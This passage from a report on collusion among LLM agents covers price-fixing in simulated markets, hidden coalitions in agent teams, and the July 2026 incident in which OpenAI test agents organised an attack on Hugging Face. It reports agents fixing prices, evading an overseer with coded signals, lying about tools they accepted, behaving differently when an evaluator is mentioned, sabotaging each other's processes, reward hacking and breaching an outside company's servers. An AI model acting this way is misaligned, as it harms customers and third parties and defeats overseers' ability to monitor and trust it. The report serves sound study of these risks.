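There is no comparable evidence yet for LLM agents. Companies have begun to use generative AI in pricing, and Fish and colleagues name the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu as examples. But Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such uses were too recent to have produced public data on any scale, and none of the studies of LLM agents described here measures prices that real customers paid. Researchers doing a study like the German one would also need to find out when each seller switched to an LLM and which one it used. Sellers have a reason not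 to disclose this, since at least one prominent law firm has warned that regulators could treat public statements about a pricing algorithm as communication with competitors.

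## Sellers that agree on prices in chat

An agent that can only post prices has to raise its own price first, and it risks losing sales if its rivals don't follow. With a chat channel, it can suggest a price and find out who accepts before raising its own. Members of a cartel have to agree on a price, monitor whether everyone keeps to it, and punish those who cheat. Messages help with the agreement and might also help with monitoring and punishment. In several simulated markets, LLM sellers with a chat channel soon used it to discuss keeping prices up, although nobody had suggested this to them. The effect of the chat on prices is less clear, because few researchers ran the same market without it.

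### A metals market with a seller chat

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, did make this comparison. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, the prices they want, much as on a stock exchange. Five buyers and five sellers, all of them LLM agents, traded lots of an unnamed heavy metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller 80 dollars and was worth 100 to a buyer, and no agent could trade more than one lot per round. At the end of each round, the auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. A matched pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the ask. The price was the average of the two, so a bid of 94 and an ask of 92 led to a trade at 93. The researchers set the opening bids between 80 and 85 and the opening asks between 95 and 100, so no one could trade until buyers raised their bids or sellers lowered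 their asks.

Agrawal and colleagues prompted each seller to secure "maximum profitability" for its company by the last round, and to balance high margins against the need to close trades. They also told it to use game theory and economics when planning its price. When the chat was on, a seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who read it before setting their next ask. The prompt didn't mention coordination, but the researchers expected capable models to treat the channel as a hint to coordinate.

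Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions with the chat and ten without it, using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. With the chat, the sellers' asks stayed above 90 dollars on average and grew more alike over time. Without it, asks also started high but fell after the first ten rounds. The two sets of sessions differed only in the chat, so this is fairly good evidence that the chat kept the asks up. Agrawal and colleagues cite Wu and co-authors (2024), who also found that sellers charged more when they could communicate.

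The evidence that buyers paid more is weaker. The average sale price was 90.52 dollars with the chat (95 per cent confidence interval 88.06 to 92.87) and 87.71 dollars without it (86.18 to 89.69). The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

In each round, five sellers had one lot each and five buyers wanted one each, so supply equalled demand at any price between the sellers' cost of 80 and the buyers' value of 100. Agrawal and colleagues use the midpoint, 90, as the competitive price. That price splits the gains evenly, but a price of 91 is not evidence that competition has failed. The difference in prices between the two sets of sessions is therefore more informative than their distance from 90.

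### Higher asks, fewer sales

The sellers that could chat made a total profit of 451 dollars per session, less than the 613 dollars made by the sellers that couldn't. The intervals overlap here as well, so the chat may not have reduced profit, but there is no sign that the chat raised it.

The likely reason is that they sold less. The profit on a lot is 10.52 at a price of 90.52 and 7.71 at a price of 87.71. Dividing total profit by these margins suggests that the sellers sold about 43 lots with the chat and 79 without it, out of a possible 150. In most of the simulations without communication, a formula decided how much customers bought. Here the buyers were agents that could wait for a better offer, and many of them waited when all the sellers held out for a high price.

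By the same rough calculation, buyers gained about 410 dollars with the chat and 980 without it. Buyers therefore lost much more than sellers did, mainly from trades that never took place rather than from higher prices. The definition by Foxabbott and co-authors requires every colluder to end up better off, so it may not cover these sellers, who coordinated and harmed their customers but may also have harmed themselves.

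The researchers also had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's private reasoning and rate it for coordination from 1 (little or none) to 4. Sellers scored higher when they had the chat. The rater gave nearly the same scores when it judged the same 500 rounds ten times, but consistent scores can still be wrong, and Agrawal and colleagues did not check them against human ratings. The researchers removed the chat messages before the rating, but a seller's notes could still mention what the others had written. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of a change in behaviour than the asks.

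The choice of model made a modest difference. Groups of GPT-4.1 sellers traded at 91.44 on average and groups of Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers (an Anthropic model from early 2025) at 88.63, because the Claude sellers more readily lowered their asks to close a deal. Three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers together traded at 89.37 and earned the most, 638 dollars, though again the intervals overlap. This experiment also mixed the two models among the buyers, and the GPT-4.1 sellers earned 603 dollars, compared with 451 in the first experiment. Changing the buyers therefore came with about as large a difference in profit as removing the chat, which could easily go unnoticed in a study that varies only the sellers.

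### A demanding boss and a regulator

In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the company's chief executive to the sellers' prompts. The executive said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades, and that a seller without healthy margins would be "decommissioned". In other sessions, the researchers added an LLM overseer that read all the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. They warned the sellers in the prompt that colluding would lead to the loss of their trading licences. Once the overseer gave its highest score, the sellers could send messages of at most five characters for the rest of the session.

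The last column of this table is an estimate that comes from dividing total profit by the average margin.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 87.71 | 613 | 79 |
| Chat | 90.52 | 451 | 43 |
| Chat and overseer | 86.24 | 365 | 58 |
| Chat and chief executive | 96.26 | 378 | 23 |
| Chat, overseer and chief executive | 96.16 | 450 | 28 |

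The chief executive's message raised the price by almost six dollars, too much to put down to chance. The sellers also talked like a cartel. In the tenth round of one session, before anyone had sold anything, a seller asking 96.77 told the others that "seller unity" was their strongest tool. But the chat may not have caused the higher prices, because the message gave each seller a reason to refuse to sell at low prices, whatever the others did. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may just have been reluctant to lower their prices. They could have tested this by sending the same message to sellers without a chat, but they report no such sessions.

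The overseer brought the price down to 86.24, clearly below the price in the ordinary chat sessions. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warning from that of the five-character limit. Some sellers tried to get around both. One planned a message that would gauge the mood "without signaling collusion or price fixing". After the limit took effect, others sent a downward arrow, an emoji or the word "wait". These signals carry much less information than a proposed price, and the sellers' asks diverged.

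When the sellers had both the overseer and the chief executive's message, the price was 96.16, almost the same as with the message alone. Monitoring agents' messages may therefore have little effect if the company also threatens the agents over their margins. Sellers under pressure earned no more than the others, so the threat didn't benefit the company in this market.

### Agreement within three rounds

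Sellers reach agreement faster in simpler markets. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a pricing game with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche.

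The agents' goal did not encourage collusion, but giving them a private channel arguably did, because rivals have few innocent reasons to talk privately. Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents matched each other's prices to the penny using a public board where they listed their offers, and Anthropic describes this as collusion too. If so, the agents didn't need the chat to collude, though it made their agreement explicit.

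Matching prices alone don't prove this. Sellers of similar products also end up with equal prices when they compete hard, because they undercut each other until prices are close to cost. So it matters whether the agents matched at 10.01 or at 20, but Anthropic gives no price levels for either version of the game. It also doesn't say how often it ran the game or which models took part. This is a developer's useful report on its own models, but it can't establish how much difference the channel made.

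The same publication describes a separate experiment, unrelated to prices, in which agents sabotaged one another. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies disabled each other's accounts and ran scripts that killed each other's processes. In some runs they later negotiated a truce, and with Claude Mythos 5 this happened 98 per cent of the time. A few groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set them. Agents in conflict can therefore make deals that leave some of their principals without what they asked for.

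*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often sellers collude when they can chat. Over ten rounds, three agents sold identical goods that cost them 10 each. In each round, every seller posted a price and could also send the others a short, non-binding message. The seller with the lowest price won the whole sale, and sellers that tied for the lowest price split it, so competition should drive the price down to about 10.

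Huang and colleagues tried three prompts, five times each. Every prompt explained the rules and told the sellers to maximise their cumulative profit, without mentioning coordination or joint pricing. The second also advised them to value long-term returns over short-term wins, and the third added a patient personality that seeks long-term rewards. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices tended to rise over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one run with the basic prompt, none with the second and three with the third.

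The third prompt recommended patience, which cartel members need, so it may have encouraged collusion without naming it. By the formula for n sellers, three sellers need a discount factor of at least two thirds to resist undercutting. But the second prompt also recommended patience, and no group that received it colluded. With so few runs, the difference might be due to chance. If the two prompts were equally likely to lead to collusion, three collusive runs out of those ten would all have the same prompt one time in six.

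In the chat logs, the sellers reached a high price in two ways. In one run, one seller raised its price and the others followed, much as in Lee's markets, except that these sellers could also discuss the next step. In the other run, the sellers openly formed a cartel without first following a leader. Huang and colleagues classify both as tacit collusion because no prompt told the agents to coordinate. By the usual distinction, both are explicit because the sellers arranged their prices in messages. The researchers ran no version without messages, so the experiment shows that agents can collude when they can chat, but not whether they would have colluded anyway.

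### Taking turns to win

A cartel that fixes a minimum price must still decide who gets the sales. Human bidding rings often take turns, and LLM agents proposed doing the same in a series of auctions described in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Three buyers and three sellers, all LLM agents, submitted sealed offers for eight rounds. As in the metals market, a matched pair traded at the midpoint of the bid and the ask. The agents could send private messages to anyone who accepted them, on a channel that the prompt compared to WhatsApp.

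One GPT-4o seller told another to ask for 71 while it asked for 70 and won. It promised that the other would win the next round. A Grok 4 seller drew up a rota for all three sellers. A Claude Sonnet 4 seller complained that one member's low prices were hurting everybody, and later claimed that the group had pushed the clearing price from 66 to 83.

The prompt told agents only to maximise their cumulative profit and gave no hint about how to use the messages. It also described each agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and said that another system handled the risk checks. The prompt contained no instruction to collude, but this wording may have made the agents less cautious because it suggested that somebody else was responsible for keeping the trades within the rules.

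OpenAI's o3 model then read the logs and gave each one an "illegality score" out of 10. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75 per cent of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71 per cent, o3 itself in 51 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39 per cent, Claude Opus 4 in 36 per cent and Grok 3 Beta, the lowest, in 19 per cent. The scores measure how incriminating o3 found the messages, so a seller could score highly by proposing a cartel that nobody joined. The post gives no average prices and no results for games without messages, so it can't show that the messages raised prices.

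Some of the high scores also involve deals between sellers and buyers, which some agents arranged when the experimenters stopped sellers from messaging each other. A Claude Opus 4 seller offered to ask for 40 if the buyer would bid 64, which produced a trade at 52. Both could have named 52, but the very low ask and very high bid moved each to the front of its queue, and because the auction settled trades at the midpoint, neither had to trade at the price it had named. A buyer and seller who agree on a price are doing ordinary business. This deal wasn't meant to raise prices for buyers, and the only traders it harmed, if any, were those pushed back in the queues. An auction that didn't settle trades at the midpoint would remove most of the incentive for such deals.

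### Vending machines

The most widely reported price agreements between LLM agents come from Vending-Bench, a test by the start-up Andon Labs. Each agent starts with 500 dollars and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, buying stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. It is scored only on its final bank balance. In a version called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs says this leads to price wars, in a description quoted by Futurism.

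In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 played Arena against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. According to the business publication Inc., Opus 4.6 told one rival it was already coordinating with another, and proposed prices of $2.50 and $3.00. Mentioning an existing partner made the offer safer to accept, because a seller that raises its price alone loses customers. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water then went to $3.00, and that the agent wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

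The link between the message and the price is unusually direct here, because the agent named the price before the others charged it. The agents aimed to earn as much as possible, and the email that let them form a cartel also had ordinary uses, such as trading stock. But one episode isn't enough to show what they would have charged without email.

Price collusion became less common in one later model, then more common again in another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models, and did worse in the test. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it played Arena against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally.

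In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in Arena. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms, so they couldn't tell which model was behind each name. All three paid $1.50 per drink. In a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

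Sol had the same incentive to cheat as a seller in the simple two-seller model. If customers always bought the cheapest drink, Sol could undercut the others and earn 64 cents on every sale until they reacted, instead of 65 cents on a third of sales. The agreement made cheating more profitable because it kept the rivals' prices at a known level.

Sol finished the round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) names Opus 5 as the winner with $11,182, but according to TechFeed that was its average when it ran a machine alone. A single round can't establish that Sol finished ahead because it broke the deal. It does show that an agent's proposal to fix prices can be a trick on its rivals, and customers may then pay less than the prices agreed in the chat.

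### Agreeing, monitoring and punishing

The agents in all these experiments easily agreed on a plan, which is the first task of a cartel. They proposed minimum prices within a few messages, and in the sealed auctions they worked out whose turn it was to win. A human cartel would have to arrange a meeting and keep it secret. The agents mostly wrote their plans down in full, which would help an investigator with access to the logs. It is still unsettled whether such messages count legally as an agreement between the firms.

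The sellers could monitor each other easily, mainly because the markets made their offers visible. The metal sellers could see every ask from the previous five rounds, and Anthropic's agents had a public list of offers. A chat adds little to monitoring when everyone can already see who cheated. It would matter more in markets with secret discounts, where a cartel has to rely on its members' own reports.

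The evidence doesn't establish that the threat of punishment keeps these sellers colluding. A seller can use the chat to threaten a price war, but the threat only works if the others believe it. The metal sellers also knew which round would be the last. Nobody can punish cheating after the last round, so in theory everyone cheats in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. But *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites an experiment by Fonseca and Normann (2012) in which human subjects who could communicate kept colluding despite this argument. LLM sellers that hold their prices when they know which round is the last may likewise be cooperating out of habit rather than because they have calculated that cheating would be punished.

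Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether agents without a chat punish a rival's price cut. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's response with what the rival did in the original. Of nine LLM set-ups that set prices without special training, only one, based on GPT-5.2, punished the cut. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one, which is a reason to discount threats in a chat log. But when the researchers told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to punish undercutting, it did so, and the seller that cut its price lost money on the cut. A message from a rival could in principle have the same effect as that instruction.

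None of the experiments with a chat included a test like this. Huang and colleagues' formal definition requires that the other sellers' responses deter cheating, but they counted runs as collusive based on prices alone. Researchers could force one member of a chatting cartel to undercut the others, then repeat the test with the chat switched off. If the others cut their prices further when they could talk, the messages would be helping to enforce the cartel as well as to set it up.

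## Coalitions within a team of agents

A team of agents has one principal and one goal, so members that form a coalition to pursue something else are colluding against that principal. Rival sellers that fix prices in a chat, by contrast, may be serving the companies that deployed them. A coalition can also harm its teammates. If two coding agents privately agree to take the easy jobs, the others get the hard ones, and the company may get worse software. To measure the damage, an auditor needs to know what the team would have achieved without the coalition, which is difficult to estimate for most real work.

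### The team's task as an optimisation problem

*Colosseum*, which Nakamura and co-authors published in 2026, avoids this difficulty by giving agents tasks whose best result the researchers can calculate. They write each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP), a format from older research on cooperating programs. A DCOP lists the agents, the choices that each agent controls, the values that each choice can take, and functions that score combinations of choices. The team's result is the sum of these scores:

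F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here x is the set of all the agents' choices. For several rounds the agents exchange messages about their plans, and then each commits to its choices. The regret of x is its shortfall from the best joint result, F(x*) − F(x), where x* is the best set of choices.

In a small example with invented scores, agents A, B and C each choose one of three jobs, and any agent that chooses the same job as another loses 3 points.

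| Agent | Fix the bug | Write tests | Write the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Of the 27 possible combinations, the best has A fixing the bug, B writing tests and C writing the manual, for a total of 10 + 7 + 5 = 22. Suppose B and C form a coalition. B tells A that it has already started on the bug, C takes the tests, and A is left with the manual. The total is then 2 + 8 + 6 = 16, so the regret is 6. B and C together gain 2 points, and A loses 8.

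The same regret could arise if B had honestly misjudged who was best at fixing bugs, so the researchers also measure who bears the loss. They calculate each agent's individual regret, which is how many more points it could have earned by changing only its own choice. B and C could not have earned more this way, so their regret is 0. A could have earned 7 by working on the bug despite the clash, 5 more than it got. The coalition advantage is the average individual regret of the other agents minus the average for the coalition's members, here 5 − 0 = 5. When all three choose the best combination, the advantage is 0.

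### Giving two teammates a private channel

The largest experiment in *Colosseum* simulates a software team dividing up its work. Each agent knows its own skills and free hours, and all of them can talk on a public channel. The researchers also gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, which they described no differently from the public one, and did not suggest using it against the others. In a further variant, they told the pair that they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximise its joint reward. They tested 19 models, each on the same ten randomly generated versions of the task, with and without the private channel.

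With the private channel alone, the coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. An LLM judge scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and its score rose by at least one point for 2 models. When the researchers told the two agents to collude, the count was 15 models on each measure.

The 58 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts any rise, however small. If the private channel had no effect, about half the models would still show a rise by chance, and 11 or more of the 19 would do so about one time in three. Averaged over all the models, the coalition advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the channel changed what agents did.

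It did change what they wrote. The judge's score rose by 0.51 on average (0.35 to 0.71), although for most models the rise was less than a full point. But some of these messages look like ordinary teamwork. In an example the researchers give of unprompted collusion, one agent privately claims a task that suits it and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" One of the judge's scales also lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so a conversation might score higher just because it is private.

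The researchers compared the judge's ratings of 36 transcripts with those of three people. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, which was fairly well on whether collusion had occurred but less well on whether agents had tried to manipulate others. Even careful human readers may therefore disagree about what a chat log shows.

The models differed, though ten versions of the task are too few to say much about any one model. Smaller models tended to gain more from the channel than larger ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a low coalition advantage in all three environments, even when told to collude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote long messages and coordinated readily, which raised its score from the judge, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short messages and its score did not change.

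The best evidence of a change in behaviour comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which the researchers ran on 50 versions of the task. The private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). However, the researchers chose this model because its first results were high, and they call the finding exploratory. Repeating the test on new versions of the task, with several models chosen in advance, would show whether the finding replicates.

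### Collusion on paper

Some agents planned to collude but did not follow through. The researchers call this "collusion on paper" and saw it in teams of six agents running on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, in which two agents were told to form a coalition. The two discussed their plans but often chose tasks that did not help the coalition. To test whether teammates were taking the good tasks first, the researchers let the colluders choose before them, but this brought no significant improvement. The colluders had passed over better tasks, which the researchers attributed to poor coordination.

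A message is therefore weak evidence that agents colluded in their actions, and an auditor who relies only on messages would accuse some agents that did no harm. The pricing agents that wrote about price wars but rarely started one showed a similar gap between words and actions. The auditor would also miss some agents that did harm, since agents may favour each other without saying so and, as the CMA notes, can hide messages in ordinary text.

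The team's total result is not enough to detect a coalition either. In the hospital environment, agents run hospital departments and schedule patients, and one agent, the provisioner, moves scarce supplies between hospitals. The researchers told some coalitions to favour themselves without lowering the team's result. Coalitions that included the provisioner usually did better than their teammates, while overall regret stayed at the ordinary level of 0.04 to 0.09, where 0 is the best result. An auditor would have to examine how the gains were shared to notice the coalition's advantage.

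The provisioner also made open sabotage more damaging. When the researchers told coalitions to harm the team even at their own expense, those with a provisioner raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. Among coalitions of department agents alone, those using GPT models raised it to between 0.13 and 0.20, and one using Kimi K2 barely raised it, to 0.07. An auditor can therefore infer less about the likely harm from a coalition's intentions if its members control little. A company with limited time for monitoring should start with the agents that control what others need.

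Colluders can also try to persuade their teammates. The researchers gave them three tactics: presenting a poor task as a helpful suggestion, claiming an organiser's authority, and offering a favour in return. The researchers describe the helpful suggestion as the most consistently effective. It reduced the coalition's average regret in five of nine combinations of model and communication network, the same number as claiming authority, but it failed less badly. Claiming authority sometimes more than doubled the coalition's usual regret, because both colluders went for the same attractive task. Each average comes from only five runs, so the ranking could easily change.

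Reading messages can still prevent collusion, even if it can't prove that agents colluded. In 40 paired runs, an LLM monitor read the private channel of two agents that had instructions to collude, and posted what it found on the public channel. This cut the coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The monitor had instructions to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, whether or not it hurt anyone, so it would also flag teammates who were only avoiding duplicate work. A few false alarms may be acceptable to a company, but they would be a much bigger problem if it used the same monitor to decide which agents to blame.

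### Accepting an unfair tool

The agents in those teams received their private channel without asking for it. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied whether agents accept such an advantage when they can refuse it. The agents played two four-player games, so a coalition harmed rivals rather than teammates. In Liar's Bar, a player lays cards face down and claims they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and they can freeze a neighbour for five turns.

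The researchers offered a player either a secret channel to one partner or secret strategic hints for the pair. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and mentioned fighting them. A player that accepted named a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Either could refuse without penalty. A neutral version of the offer still described private access for two players but left out any mention of unfairness or fighting.

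The table gives the percentage of offers that each model accepted in Liar's Bar. The last four are newer models that the researchers tested later, with 50 offers for each figure.

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Hints, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models (Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen2.5-7B) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
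| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 58 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Ten of the original twelve models accepted almost every unfair offer. The four newer models refused more of them, but all four accepted the channel every time when the offer was worded neutrally. The neutral result matters because someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to tell them that a tool is unfair. A general willingness to accept tools doesn't explain why the two original models that had refused changed their answer, because under similar neutral wording they accepted harmless tools open to every player at most 37 per cent of the time.

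One model that refuses to join can block coalitions that other models try to form, at least while they keep choosing it as a partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but nearly always picked Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers to partner led to an alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested how agents used the tools with only four small open models. In Liar's Bar, players with the secret channel challenged 31 per cent of the time, down from 98 per cent, and their points per game rose from 10 to 32. About three quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner. This is much better evidence than a plan alone, because the agents' conduct changed in the way they had promised.

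In Cleanup, the victims' average score fell from 5.5 to 0.3 after the channel opened, while the colluders' score didn't rise (6.8 before, 5.9 after). Like the metal sellers with a chat, the colluders harmed others without a clear gain for themselves. Zeng and Rudzicz still count this as collusion because the pair's cumulative score rose above the score in games without tools.

After making the neutral offer, the researchers also asked the newer models whether they had accepted a tool. The agents denied a recorded acceptance in 72 of 456 cases and kept the tool in 65 of those. They almost never lied when an observer could check the record. When the observer could see only its report, Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting the tool every time, and it often denied accepting fair tools as well. Claude Opus 5 never denied a recorded acceptance. Investigators should therefore rely on the system's record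 of which tools were active, not on an agent's account.

### Does the offer create the behaviour?

Offering agents a secret tool may suggest that they ought to use it. Liar's Bar rewards deception, and agents were told in the standard offer that the game's designer had chosen to provide the tool, so a player could reasonably take it for part of the game. Accepting it would then break none of the designer's rules, although it would still harm the other players. Zeng and Rudzicz reply that the other players had not agreed to the tool and could not detect it. When they removed the reference to the designer, acceptance fell from 100 to 52 per cent for GPT-4.1 and to zero for Qwen2.5-7B, but stayed at 96 per cent or more for the other eight models that had accepted the tool. The designer's apparent approval therefore explains some acceptances but not most.

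The instruction to win also had a partial effect. When the researchers removed the sentences telling agents to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent, but it still accepted every channel. The eight open models answered as before. They still knew the scoring rules, however, so there was little need to tell them to score points.

The private channel in *Colosseum* is a more neutral test because its description contains no hint of unfairness or advantage. But it gives two agents more room to communicate as well as more secrecy, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate these effects. Giving two agents an extra channel that everyone else can read could separate them. If those agents gained as much as agents with a private channel, the gain would be due to better communication.

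Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the neutral channel in all 50 trials in which the prompt did not mention an evaluator. It never accepted when the prompt mentioned one, even if the evaluator could not see its decision. A low acceptance rate in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the same agent would refuse in deployment.

Both experiments measure what agents do with an opportunity someone else created, so they can't show how often agents would build their own channel, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

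## The Hugging Face attack and the question of responsibility

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing built their own message board and used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them shared the board for several days, and about 700 took part in the attack.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote, and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. METR took no payment, though it used about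 $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but METR says it removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the account notes it.

### What the agents were told

Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit security flaws in software. To prove that it had succeeded, the agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions named one flaw, told the agent to use only that flaw, and warned that any other approach would fail. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to work together.

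ExploitGym's makers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible because the named flaw didn't let anyone reach the flag. They hadn't intended this, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and while searching a shared internal system they noticed traces of other agents.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally screen the model's cyber activity.

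### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message asking others for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. They soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the named flaw. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that obtained its flag improperly.

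The agents spent days trying to get around a check that, as far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not set up. They could apparently have passed by handing in the flag.

The agents' interest in Hugging Face grew out of that effort. The agent that had founded the board saw a restricted dataset there, with records of another AI model taking a similar test, and asked whether anyone had login details. Another agent posted working ones on 10 July. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects and joined in. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 gained deeper access and began assigning parts of the attack to others.

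The attack faded on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar test.

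### How goals spread

The agents started with a task, and none of them set out to break into a company. They tried to deceive the scorer because the task was impossible, and joined the board's projects because these might help them do so. According to *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the causes OpenAI lists for the incident include reward hacking (getting a high score by methods that the test's designers did not want) and agents adopting goals from one another.

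METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their stated reasons. Each transcript could receive several labels.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
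| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

If these figures are right, most agents joined because the board's project suited their own purposes, and only a quarter because another agent had given them a job. But METR did not check the labels in detail, and the agents that assigned them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis.

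The agents also gave up their own chances to help the group. Organisers recruited agents to run experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks but might reveal how the scorer worked. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, came under pressure from the others, and finally wrote, "Sacrifice rational." METR looked for agents that took help without giving any and did not notice any. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of this behaviour, but METR did not investigate that possibility.

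### Which agent caused the attack?

The usual legal test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. For almost any single agent in this attack, it probably would have. Even the founder of the message board may not have been essential, because other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier without the founder's knowledge. OpenAI dates unexpected communication between its agents to May. Two agents independently came up with personal mailboxes. The busiest organiser of the early days sent about 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July and about 5 per cent two days later, when other organisers were more active.

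An invented example shows how little one agent can matter. Suppose 700 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of finding a way into a company, and their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9 per cent

Removing one agent lowers this by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Starting only 69 agents lowers it to about 50 per cent. The operator's choice of how many agents to start therefore matters far more than what any one of them does. Real copies of a model are not independent, because they tend to have the same ideas and get stuck in the same places. But this also means that if one copy finds a way in, another would probably have found it later.

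Under a looser test, an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of acts that together were enough to produce the harm. The agent that found the way in meets this test, and so do many others that supplied login details, tools or access. The test therefore gives an investigator many causes and no way to rank them.

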